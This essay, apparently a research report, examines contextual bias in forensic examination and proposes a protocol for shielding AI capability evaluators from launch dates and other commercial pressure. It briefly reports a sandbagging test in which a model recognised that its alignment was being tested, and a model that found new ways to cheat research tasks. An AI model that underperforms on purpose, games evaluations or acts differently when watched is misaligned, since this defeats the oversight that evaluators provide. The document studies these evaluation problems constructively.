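The ratings are a matter of judgment, and laboratories have to decide how high a rating justifies withholding information from an examiner. Examiners who fill in the worksheet for their own case also have to read the biasing information to rate it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues accept this use, but say the method works best if a case manager or a standing rule sorts the information first.

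### Second examiners and decoys

In blind re-examination, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's verdict. In the Mayfield case, a blind verifier would not have felt pressure to agree with Green, but would still have seen the same misleading resemblance. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first one's verdict, so the laboratory also has to send some cases without a match.

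Verifiers seem to disagree with the first examiner more often when they don't know the first verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the odds of disagreement between two firearms examiners were about five times higher when the second was blind. If examiners who know the first verdict disagree with it in 10% of cases, five times the odds would mean about 36%. This is good evidence that knowing a verdict makes examiners more likely to agree with it, but it doesn't show which examiner was right. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon verification that isn't blind, and say researchers urgently need to find out how well blind verification works.

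Another procedure resembles a police line-up. The examiner compares the print from the crime scene with several others, including the suspect's and some decoys that the laboratory knows can't match. This removes the suggestion that comes from seeing only one candidate. It also exposes mistakes. If an innocent suspect's print is among five decoys that look equally similar to the crime-scene print, an examiner who wrongly declares a match will pick a decoy five times out of six, and the laboratory will know at once.

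The decoys have to closely resemble the print being identified, however. The database search had picked out Mayfield's print for its similarity, so it would have stood out among ordinary decoys. Line-ups also make examiners more cautious about declaring any match, according to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, so part of the fall in false matches may come with more missed true matches.

### Workable is not the same as accurate

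Most of the evidence from working laboratories shows only that these procedures are feasible. The largest project, for the US National Institute of Justice, covered case managers, sequential unmasking and blind re-examination. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) reports interviews with 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies around the world. Some called the procedures hopelessly impractical, but others were already using them. A few laboratories finished cases faster because examiners no longer spent time reading irrelevant details.

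Thompson also helped survey 488 members of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, of whom 174 replied. Most accepted that contextual bias was a potential problem, but most of their laboratories had not introduced procedures such as sequential unmasking. The directors who replied may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

As part of the same project, New Zealand's government forensic laboratory tried a new protocol for working out how bloodstains formed. The trial went well enough that the laboratory planned to extend the protocol to other disciplines. In Costa Rica, a questioned documents section, which examines items such as disputed handwriting, has piloted linear sequential unmasking together with training and hidden test cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) describes the pilot as a foundation for full-scale use but gives no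 error rates.

To show that a procedure improves accuracy, researchers need to test examiners with and without it on evidence whose source is known. The bloodstain research included an experiment with known answers, but it tested the effect of context, not a remedy. Forty-six examiners judged 12 patterns and found it surprisingly hard to tell the true cause from a plausible alternative. Other evidence and facts from the investigation influenced them, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. If that result holds, a case manager would help bloodstain examiners more than a blind verifier would. However, most studies in other disciplines have found that a colleague's verdict does influence examiners.

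The most direct evidence on accuracy concerns line-ups, in which examiners compare the evidence with samples from several people. In a 1984 experiment by Miller, which Krane and colleagues describe in a reply to a critic, 12 people trained in handwriting analysis examined three forged cheques. Six received biasing information and a handwriting sample from one suspect. Four of these six wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one could not decide, and one correctly ruled the suspect out. The other six received samples from three people and no biasing information, and all correctly ruled out the three people.

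The difference is large, but Miller changed two things at once, so either the line-up or the missing information could explain it. Only four of the 12 had qualified as experts in court. Quigley-McBride (2020), in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, tested novices on fingerprints and found that line-ups neutralised the effect of contextual information. Using line-ups only for verification, which would be much cheaper, also worked. It is unclear whether experienced examiners would benefit as much, especially as withholding case details made no difference to the fingerprint experts Pena and colleagues tested.

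There is even less evidence from outside the pattern-matching disciplines. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) cites a review of research on mental health experts in which most studies examined the effects of bias and few described an effective remedy.

### Houston's hidden tests

Examiners normally know when they are being tested, and they may take more care when they do. The Houston Forensic Science Center has therefore mixed fake cases into examiners' ordinary work since 2015. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that this is possible because case managers act as intermediaries between the police and the examiners. If examiners dealt directly with the police, they could soon find out that a case wasn't real.

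Convincing fake cases are hard to make. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts spotted some early tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who catches a fake case and charges $1 for a wrong guess.

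By the end of 2018, staff had completed 901 tests and recognised 51 of them as tests. Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 results were satisfactory, and that the unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The people who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

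"Satisfactory" is a generous standard, though, because an examiner who reports no match still passes if the computer search fails to find the right person. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) covers 376 test prints that Houston's examiners received over two years. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. The search had returned the right candidate in only two of those cases, so nearly all the misses were due to the software. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 68% of the clearest prints and 31% of the worst.

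The firearms tests show a similar pattern. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases.

| True answer | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 37 | 106 | 0 |

Examiners avoided errors partly by declining to decide in 43% of these comparisons. (Neuman and colleagues report 40.3%, which also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of the inconclusive answers were probably sensible. Two examiners had also agreed on every conclusion. Even so, finding no false matches in 143 comparisons would be compatible with a true false-match rate of about 2%, and the uncertainty is even greater because many comparisons came from the same case.

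A hard test can give a very different result. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test from a commercial provider, which examiners knew was a test. For three bullets that came from a different gun of a similar type, 19% of the answers were false matches. Some of the examiners who made these errors later told a committee that expectations or task-irrelevant information had influenced them. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the difficulty of the test is also described.

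Houston's tests can't show whether blinding prevents errors, because the laboratory did not compare shielded examiners with unshielded ones. It also ran 40 blind verifications of firearms work, in which the second examiner knew the check was blind but did not know the first examiner's conclusion. In eight of them, the two examiners reached different conclusions, and each time they agreed on an answer after discussing it. Blind verification revealed these disagreements, but it is unclear how many of the final answers it improved.

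A laboratory could use hidden tests to measure contextual bias. It could submit equally difficult prints, half with a suggestive case file and half with a neutral one, and compare the errors.

### What clinical trials add

Medical researchers have compared blinded and unblinded judgments on a much larger scale. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients get a treatment, and assessors then judge how the patients are doing. An assessor who knows who got the treatment may see improvement that isn't there.

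*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Its main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. A companion review in 2013 found an exaggeration of 68% in 16 trials that measured outcomes on a scale.

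Disagreement about very few patients can produce such a bias. Suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and blinded assessors judge that 40 of the treated and 50 of the untreated are still ill. The odds ratio is 0.67. Suppose an unblinded assessor agrees about 190 of the patients but judges five more treated patients well and five more untreated patients ill. The odds ratio is then 0.44, about a third lower. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that blinded and unblinded assessors could agree most of the time and the bias could still be substantial.

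Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They compared trials with and without blinding, using 142 meta-analyses, which combine trials of similar treatments, and covering 1,153 trials in all. For subjective outcomes, trials with unblinded assessors found almost exactly the same benefit on average as trials with blinded assessors.

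| | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Moustgaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Two kinds of assessor in the same trial | Different trials of similar treatments |
| Unblinded odds ratio divided by blinded odds ratio | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.43 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

A figure below 1 means the unblinded results were more favourable to the treatment. The first design is better at isolating the assessor's influence because the patients and treatment are the same in both sets of results. In the second design, trials with blinded assessors may also differ from those without in size, patients or quality, which could hide a bias or create one. Published reports may also misdescribe who was blinded, which would make the comparison less reliable.

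The second design better represents ordinary trials. Researchers who use two sets of assessors may expect a problem, so the bias in the 21 trials could be larger than is typical. The bias also varied greatly between trials. In some, the unblinded assessors rated the treatment less favourably than the blinded ones did, and biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. Their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are compatible with a modest average exaggeration of 4% to 14%. Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people believe, but also that their study may have missed a real effect, and they advise researchers to keep blinding. Hróbjartsson's design is more informative on the narrower question of whether knowledge can shift an assessor's judgment, but it leaves the usual size of the effect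 uncertain.

### Cost, delay and lost information

Many forensic practitioners accept that bias exists but doubt that these procedures are worth the effort. In *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, Camilleri, Abarno and colleagues (2019) assessed the risk of bias in several disciplines at South Australia's state laboratory. They support simple, cheap measures but see limited benefit in resource-intensive ones, and argue that laboratories should weigh this risk like any other business risk.

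Krane and colleagues reply that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing. That is plausible, since it only changes the order of steps, but other procedures cost more. In 2018, the Houston laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for hidden tests, nearly all of it for toxicology, and about $28,000 on ordinary tests bought from outside. Labour is the larger expense, since Hundl and colleagues estimate that a hidden testing programme needs at least two full-time staff. Blind re-examination also takes a second examiner's time. Dror and colleagues suggest treating the first examiner's uncertainty about a trace as a warning sign, so laboratories could reserve re-examination for those cases.

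Some of Thompson's interviewees found that examiners saved time by reading less, and in such cases the objection that blinding causes delay is weaker. The more serious risk is that examiners lose useful information. A case manager may not realise that a detail matters, and seeing the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. Sequential procedures partly reduce this risk because they postpone relevant information instead of withholding it, and let examiners make some revisions after they see it.

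These procedures work less well where experts disagree about what their job is. Some bloodstain analysts think they should interpret only the stains, while others want to use witness statements and medical reports to reconstruct the crime. Thompson recommends that laboratories keep conclusions based on the stains alone separate from those that use other evidence, so that a court can tell which is which. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, finds it unclear how crime scene investigators could follow the expanded method in practice.

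The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how much the procedures help. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, wrote in response to Krane and colleagues that the frequency of bias in DNA analysis was unknown, so a laboratory that adopted their proposal wouldn't know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, added that many of the supporting experiments had used students, and that a hasty solution could create worse problems.

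Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed but did not want to wait for it. They argued that expectations influence people in every field where psychologists have looked, and that a justice system that demands proof beyond reasonable doubt should put the burden on those who deny the problem. Their advice was "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." This is persuasive for cheap measures, since a laboratory loses little if they prove unnecessary, but less so for expensive ones, which compete with better equipment and training for money. Laboratories could answer Wells by running hidden tests before and after they introduce a procedure and comparing the error rates.

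## What an information protocol for AI evaluations would contain

An AI company could combine these forensic procedures into a single protocol that runs from the first test plan to the release decision. No company appears to have published one, so the protocol below is a proposal based on forensic practice. AI developers and evaluators already take a few of the steps, usually for other reasons.

The work falls into four roles. Testers run the tests and draw out the model's abilities. Graders mark the transcripts. A judging panel reads the marked results and says whether the model has crossed the threshold. An information manager knows the whole context and decides what the others receive. Executives still sign the final judgment, but they have the panel's written verdict when they do.

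### Who learns what, and when

| Fact | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and capability threshold | Testers and panel | Before testing |
| Tasks and marking rules | Testers, graders and panel | Before testing |
| Tools and safeguards active in the test | Testers, then panel | Before testing; with the results |
| Hours and tokens spent on elicitation | Panel | With the results |
| Transcripts under code names | Graders and panel | As tests finish |
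| Which code name is the new model | Panel | After its first verdict |
| The developer's own test results | Panel | After its first verdict |
| The previous model's verdict | Panel | After its first verdict |
| Opinions of staff and other evaluators | Panel | After its first verdict |
| Planned users and safeguards | Executives | For the release decision |
| Release date, revenue and rivals' launches | Executives | Any time; the panel may learn them after its final verdict |
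| The verdict that leaders hope for | Nobody | Never |

The panel does get the previous verdict and other people's opinions, but only after an independent first reading of the tests.

A company could use the worksheet from Quigley-McBride and colleagues to draw up its own table. The information manager should fill in the worksheet once and apply the resulting table to every model as a standing rule.

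### Before the model arrives

The information manager has to come from outside the product team and should not report to anyone with a launch deadline. This person handles the evaluators' questions, removes irrelevant details from what colleagues send the evaluators, and does not vote on the verdict. The manager can still bias the result by choosing which facts to pass on, so the manager logs every message and outside reviewers can read the log. No AI company is known to have such a post.

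The company then writes down the tasks, the elicitation budget, the stopping rule and the decision criterion. Some evaluators already do much of this. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff at Britain's AI Security Institute documented, reviewed and approved their experiments before they started work with a new model. They also drafted the report, including the kind of headline claims they expected to make. They left the final prompts open because testers can only tune prompts once they have the model.

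Drafting an expected headline could itself create an expectation. Evaluators could avoid this by writing two drafts, one for "crossed" and one for "not crossed".

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a criterion that a company could copy almost directly. The company lists five conditions and puts the model in a higher risk tier if it meets at least three. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards. The company sends the list to government institutes in Britain and the United States before testing, and has to acknowledge any later change. The expert panel condition leaves the most discretion, so those experts would need shielding most.

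Anthropic has published at least one such mark before a test. It wrote in its August Risk Report that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on CoBench, in which models diagnose engineering problems that Anthropic's staff once solved. It applied the same mark to Mythos 5.1 in September.

Under one possible stopping rule, testers keep doubling the token budget until a doubling raises the score by less than two percentage points or the budget reaches 100 million tokens. If the score is still rising at that limit, the panel must treat it as a lower bound on the model's capability and can't clear the model on that score alone. The plan also sets a standard testing period, so that testers can't tell from its length whether a launch is close.

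The rule for when to stop testing should not make it easier to stop after a reassuring result than after a concerning one. The AI Security Institute was piloting three tiers of testing, from automated tests that take a few days to expert work that can take several weeks, and moved up a tier when it found something concerning or surprising. This saves time, but a falsely reassuring result in the first tier ends the testing, which the institute listed as an open question. Evaluators could follow up a random one in five reassuring results with the next tier of tests.

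### Testing and grading

Graders and panel members see each model under a code name, mixed with older models whose abilities evaluators already know well. The Frontier Model Forum lists comparison with earlier models among the common types of assessment, so companies often already have the older results. Hiding which model is which is the part added from forensic science. The older models also have to run with the same tools and budget as the new one. According to OpenAI, METR did something similar when it changed its testing software and re-evaluated models under the new setup.

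Including older models would also show whether the panel's criterion is changing. Suppose a panel reads 50 transcripts from a 2025 model in March and decides that 20 of them would give an attacker real help. In September, new panel members read the same transcripts under another code name and count only 12. Because the transcripts are identical, the panel's threshold for concern has probably risen, which a company would miss if it compared only the latest verdicts.

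Most older models can only supply examples of weaker performance, so evaluators could mix in work by people for examples of real expertise. Anthropic reports that Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given 57 people a test of designing biological sequences and grades AI models by the same rubric. If a panel judged anonymous work by leading specialists to be below specialist level, its criterion would be too strict.

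Instructions for AI graders contain the marking rules and nothing about consequences. Prompts for the model under test should also leave out consequences. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. Apollo mentioned the stakes to see whether the model would underperform on purpose, but evaluators running an ordinary capability test have no reason to mention them.

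Testers then look for mistakes that made the score too high or too low. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on research tasks, software checked every transcript for problems such as broken tools, refusals and cheating, and people checked every run with a top score. The manual check was sensible because the model had found two new ways to cheat, but checking just the top scores by hand can only lower the result. Under the protocol, people would also read a random sample of the failed runs.

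### The first verdict and later changes

Each panel member records a verdict and a confidence level, such as "not crossed, 70%", before any discussion. The information manager files these and only then reveals which model is new, how it did in the developer's own tests, and what other people think of it. The panel then records a second verdict. Executives receive both verdicts, so they can see how much of the final judgment came from the tests and how much from other people's opinions.

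Whether evaluators mark their tests before or after receiving the developer's information could matter in a review like METR's of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in the model's system card. METR had access to the model for ten business days and also used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In METR's own tests, the model did worst on the two tasks that needed the most judgment, and METR said this was consistent with the researcher's impressions. This agreement is good evidence if METR marked its tests before learning those impressions, and weaker evidence otherwise.

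Outside evaluators have a good reason to want a developer's results early. If the developer's score is much higher than theirs, they may have set up the model badly. The AI Security Institute asked for such results so that it could calibrate its own. The information manager could pass on setup advice before testing but hold back the scores. If the two sets of scores then differ a lot, in either direction, the panel may reopen the tests, but the first result stays on file.

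Panel members who change their verdict log the date, the reason and the evidence. "I misread transcript 14" is an acceptable reason, but "the research team seemed surprised" is not. The same rule applies to changes towards "crossed". Executives can overrule the panel only in writing, and the board receives both verdicts.

A second panel re-reads a sample of the transcripts without knowing the first panel's verdict. The sample includes borderline transcripts that the first panel decided in each direction, so the second panel can't infer the verdict from a transcript's inclusion. A company with too few experts could borrow some from an outside evaluator.

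Some panel members will learn the release date anyway, from a calendar invitation or a remark in the corridor. They tell the information manager, who logs what they learned and when, and nobody punishes them. Any verdict they have already filed still counts. If they haven't filed one, someone else takes their place, or the company reports the result with and without their verdict. At the end, panel members guess the release date and say which code name they think was the new model. If most guess the date correctly, the company can't claim that it shielded them.

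### The Opus 4.6 survey, redesigned

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 had flaws that this protocol should catch. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a better description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It also recommended a scale that either accepts any percentage or includes an option for a chance below 1%. The table adds a check for wording effects and a follow-up that treats high and low answers alike.

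| Original survey | Redesigned survey | What the change would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The title, opening line and a label hinted at the purpose and the expected answer | Neutral wording, with the original wording for a random half | Whether the hints lowered people's answers |
| The lowest answer was "unlikely", below 50% | Any percentage from 0 to 100 | Whether "unlikely" meant 1% or 49% |
| 16 respondents | 100 respondents, who also report how much they have used the model | How common each view is, and whether heavy users differ |
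| Conversations with the five who gave high answers | The same written questions for everyone | How many low answers were also mistakes |
| One final count | Answers before and after the follow-up | How much the follow-up changed |

The key question might read: "If we spent three months improving its tools, how likely is it that this model could do the job of an entry-level researcher in your area?"

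If the 16 respondents had been a random sample, five high answers would be consistent with 11–59% of the workforce holding that view. With 31 high answers out of 100, the range would narrow to 22–41%. But a larger sample wouldn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, so the redesigned survey also needs to record how much each respondent has used the model.

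Comparing the wordings would detect only a large effect. If answers vary by about 25 percentage points from person to person, two groups of 50 people would usually be enough to detect a 14-point difference, but could easily miss a 5-point one.

An online form could immediately flag contradictions like those that led to Anthropic's follow-up, show everyone the same message, and let them change either answer. It would also flag a contradiction that the follow-up would have missed, where someone says the model can run week-long projects alone but is unlikely to replace a researcher.

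The same problem came up when staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and concluded that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. It acknowledged that its focus on positive claims "provides some selection bias". A two-sided check would also examine some projects where nobody had reported a major contribution.

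### What cannot be hidden

Code names won't disguise a new model for long. Graders may recognise it from its style, from its answers about recent events, or because it completes a task that no earlier model could. The software around a model can also identify it. For example, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, so evaluators who do this will know the model is OpenAI's. An information manager who tried to remove every such sign would also remove evidence. But people who recognise a new model may still not know when it will launch, so the rest of the protocol can work even if code names fail.

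The release date is harder to hide from people who work at the company. The main evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace Anthropic's researchers came from those researchers' daily use of the model before its release. A company can hide the date from the panel that reads reports of such use, but most of the people who write the reports will know that a launch is coming.

Evaluators may also guess that a launch is near when they receive a request to test, since companies often ask for testing when they are preparing a launch. Regular testing would make such requests less informative. If a company launches four models a year and also sends its evaluators eight other versions, such as training snapshots or older models under new code names, only one request in three would be for an upcoming launch. The extra rounds would take a lot of scarce expert time, though some could also serve as the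 comparison with older models.

Shielding can hide only the details that make a company's preference pressing, such as an imminent launch or a waiting customer. Evaluators will still know which verdict the company usually prefers, and the details may add little influence beyond that knowledge.

### A version for a small team

A company with three evaluators can't fill every role, but it can keep the easiest parts of the protocol. One of the three acts as information manager, deals with the product team and doesn't vote. Before testing, the team emails its criterion and stopping rule to someone outside the company to create a dated record. A short script gives the transcripts random names and mixes in some from an older model. The other two read samples of both failed and successful runs and write down their verdicts before discussing them.

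This version has no second panel, and two people who share an office with the information manager will probably pick up hints. For such a team, the most valuable steps are setting the criterion in advance and recording separate verdicts, because both still help if the secrecy fails.

A lone evaluator who already knows the launch date can still write down the criterion first and record a verdict before talking to colleagues. Quigley-McBride and colleagues consider their worksheet useful at any point in an analyst's work because it can alert people to information that might sway them. This is a weak safeguard because people rarely see bias in themselves.

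### What evaluators hide now

A limited web search found no company, evaluator or government institute that withholds release dates from the people who judge its models. The search did not cover the detailed terms of the embedded evaluators' autumn 2026 agreements, and some organisations may withhold dates without announcing it.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. In medicine, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got the treatment. In this evaluation, it meant that Google could not see the test questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

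A company that sees the questions may train on them, even by accident, which would inflate its later scores. An evaluator who receives the model's weights could leak a very valuable product. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to both problems. The company sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before uploading anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software on the machine. Each then approves the code the other wants to run. The enclave runs the test and releases the results only to the people both sides have agreed on.

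AVERI, a research institute specialising in AI evaluation, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests.

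AVERI's staff judged the answers to the MLCommons questions and knew whose model they were testing. They were under little commercial pressure, because no launch depended on the result. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) had come out more than a year earlier.

The technical protection also had gaps. Evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted, and Google's own services helped confirm which software was running. Trask and colleagues found that coordinating people, legal agreements and code reviews had replaced computing power as the main obstacle. A protocol that also managed information about launches would add to that work.

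The same technology could still help with shielding. An enclave could run several models and label their answers at random, so no one could look up which answers came from the new model until the panel had submitted its verdict. Trask and colleagues don't propose this, and nobody seems to have tried it.

The AI Security Institute has come closer to the forensic approach. In its early work it divided its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gave people access only to what they needed to know. It also used code names for the main AI companies and for each round of pre-release testing. These measures kept information from people outside the testing team, but not from the testers. The institute could probably use the same lists to hide release dates from many of its evaluators.

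Some AI evaluations already use blinding for other purposes. According to VentureBeat, Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has users compare AI models in blind tests, but those tests measure what users value, not whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic also seems not to have told the graders of its second rice exercise which teams included specialists.

Published reporting standards cover disclosure of methods but not blinding. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to describe their graders, how they worked and how closely they agreed. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report the claim they tested, the setup, the budget and their checks for errors. Neither standard includes an item on what the graders knew about the launch. Adding a question about whether they knew the planned release date would fill this gap.

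### A trial with the same transcripts

To measure how knowing about a launch affects verdicts, researchers could give professional evaluators identical transcripts from older models under code names. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the company plans to release the model in five days and that a "crossed" verdict would delay it. The other half would read an equally long but irrelevant passage, perhaps about which office had run the tests, in case extra text alone affects verdicts.

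Everyone would get the same pay and hours, so neither allegiance nor lack of time could explain a difference. Most of the transcripts should be borderline, because context tends to influence those judgments most. Others should have a known answer, such as a simulated cyberattack that either succeeded or failed. If the launch makes evaluators stricter about saying "crossed", they will miss more successes but mistake fewer failures for successes. If it only makes them careless, they will make more of both errors.

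Suppose evaluators who haven't heard about a launch say "crossed" for half of the borderline transcripts. The trial would need about 110 people, each judging 20 borderline transcripts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% among evaluators who have heard about it. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 450 people, and there may not be that many with the right skills. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments.

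Researchers could use fewer participants if each person judged several models, randomly described as either launching next week or having no launch planned. But participants might guess the trial's purpose and try to appear unbiased.

The trial involves some deception, so participants would have to consent to that possibility and hear the truth afterwards. An invented launch also puts less pressure on participants than a real one, because they wouldn't own shares in the company or have to face disappointed colleagues. Finding no effect would therefore not prove that real stakes are harmless.

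An AI company could test the effect of shielding in real evaluations by shielding a random half of its judging panel at each launch and keeping the two halves apart until they had filed their verdicts. With eight panel members and five launches a year, it would collect only 20 shielded and 20 unshielded verdicts annually, but several companies could pool their results. The test could also show that shielding makes verdicts less cautious, since some evaluators may be more careful when they know that the public is about to get the model.

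## The argument for shielding, premise by premise

Nobody is known to have run either kind of trial, so the argument for shielding AI evaluators draws mostly on evidence from other fields. It has five premises:

1. Threshold judgments leave room for discretion.
2. Knowing the commercial stakes shifts those judgments.
3. Evaluators can judge well without knowing the stakes.
4. A company can withhold the stakes at a tolerable cost.
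5. Withholding them adds something that other remedies don't.

A company doesn't have to be sure of all five premises, because an easy precaution can be worth taking against a problem that may not exist. But if any premise is clearly false, shielding wastes effort or does harm.

### Could better thresholds remove the discretion?

Evaluators' discretion may be a flaw that companies should fix rather than manage. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that capability thresholds should be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds them. Evaluators should settle the thresholds when they design the tests, not during the evaluation. If companies managed this, evaluators would have little discretion for a launch date to influence.

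The paper's own example shows how hard that is. One possible threshold is that a model can write malicious code and move through a network with a high probability of evading standard security software. Evaluators could define "high probability" in advance as 90% of attempts against three named products. They would still have to decide whether a failed attempt was caused by the model, and how to judge a model that reached 88% and was still improving.

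Numerical results don't remove discretion either. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and no two teams reached the same set of results. AI evaluators with a fixed test plan have less freedom than those teams, who chose their own statistical models. The premise is therefore strongest for overall assessments of mixed evidence and weakest for a benchmark with a fixed pass mark. A company that can write a clearer threshold should do so before it hides launch dates from evaluators.

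### Do the forensic findings carry over?

Most of the forensic experiments gave examiners a hint about the right answer, such as a confession or a colleague's verdict. A launch date makes one answer inconvenient without hinting at which is right, so these experiments don't establish that a launch date would bias evaluators.

Some forensic examiners know which answer people want. Thompson collected DNA analysts' laboratory notes, including one from California in which an analyst wrote that a prosecutor "wants to connect this guy to scene w/DNA". The notes show that analysts knew the stakes, but not that this changed their results. The experiment in which psychologists scored the same offenders differently for the prosecution and the defence is more relevant because it found a change in results, although it tested allegiance rather than knowledge of the stakes. Thompson also cites a 1992 study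 by Ditto and Lopez on how people apply different decision criteria to conclusions they like and dislike, a kind of shift that would matter in capability evaluations. Gupta and colleagues varied the stated consequences of a verdict, but their graders were language models.

AI evaluators also differ from fingerprint examiners in that they usually work in groups, which might cancel out individual bias. *Bias in judgement*, a review of research comparing individuals with groups, found no general pattern in which of the two is more biased. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the answer depends most of all on how the group reaches its decision.

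Suppose a model is dangerous but close to the threshold, and five evaluators vote independently on whether it has crossed. Each has a 60% chance of voting "crossed" if they don't know the launch date, and a 45% chance if they do.

| Who decides | Chance of "crossed", date hidden | Chance of "crossed", date known |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 60% | 45% |
| A majority of five | 68% | 41% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 95% |

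Majority voting nearly doubles the effect of the bias, from 15 percentage points to about 28. Letting any one evaluator trigger a "crossed" verdict almost removes the effect, but would cause many false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly says "crossed" for 10% of safe models, the group would wrongly say it for 41%. When the danger is obvious, a majority vote reduces the effect of the bias instead. If each evaluator's chance of saying "crossed" falls from 95% to 80%, the group's chance falls by only about six points.

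AI evaluations last for weeks, which gives evaluators time to catch mistakes, but also more decisions to make and more chances to hear what their leaders hope for. According to one psychological theory of accountability, people who know the views of those they answer to often adopt them to save effort, while people who don't know them try to anticipate objections and become more self-critical. The theory applies to people who haven't already committed themselves to a position, which is a reason to record verdicts early.

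It is less clear whether people's preferences influence numerical work. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed 1,253 estimates from 71 of the immigration teams. About 12% of the estimates from teams that wanted tougher immigration laws were significantly negative, compared with 3% from teams that wanted looser ones. Five research design choices accounted for roughly two thirds of the difference in the teams' estimates.

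Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that a coding error had excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that correcting it makes the effect statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error. Few teams opposed immigration, so the result can depend on a handful of them. There is little doubt that analysts can reach different numbers from the same data, but this disputed result is weak evidence that their preferences determine which ones.

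The last difference is feedback, which makes AI evaluation look more vulnerable. Forensic laboratories can test examiners on prints whose source is known, but an AI evaluator who wrongly clears a model may never find out unless someone misuses it. If the evaluator concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards, which may prevent the harm that would have proved the verdict right. Kalkar and colleagues recommend hiding test cases in evaluators' routine work, which would help wherever a test has a known answer.

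This is the weakest of the five premises. A launch date plausibly makes evaluators slower to report that a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody has measured the effect, and it could even make them quicker.

### The case for telling evaluators more

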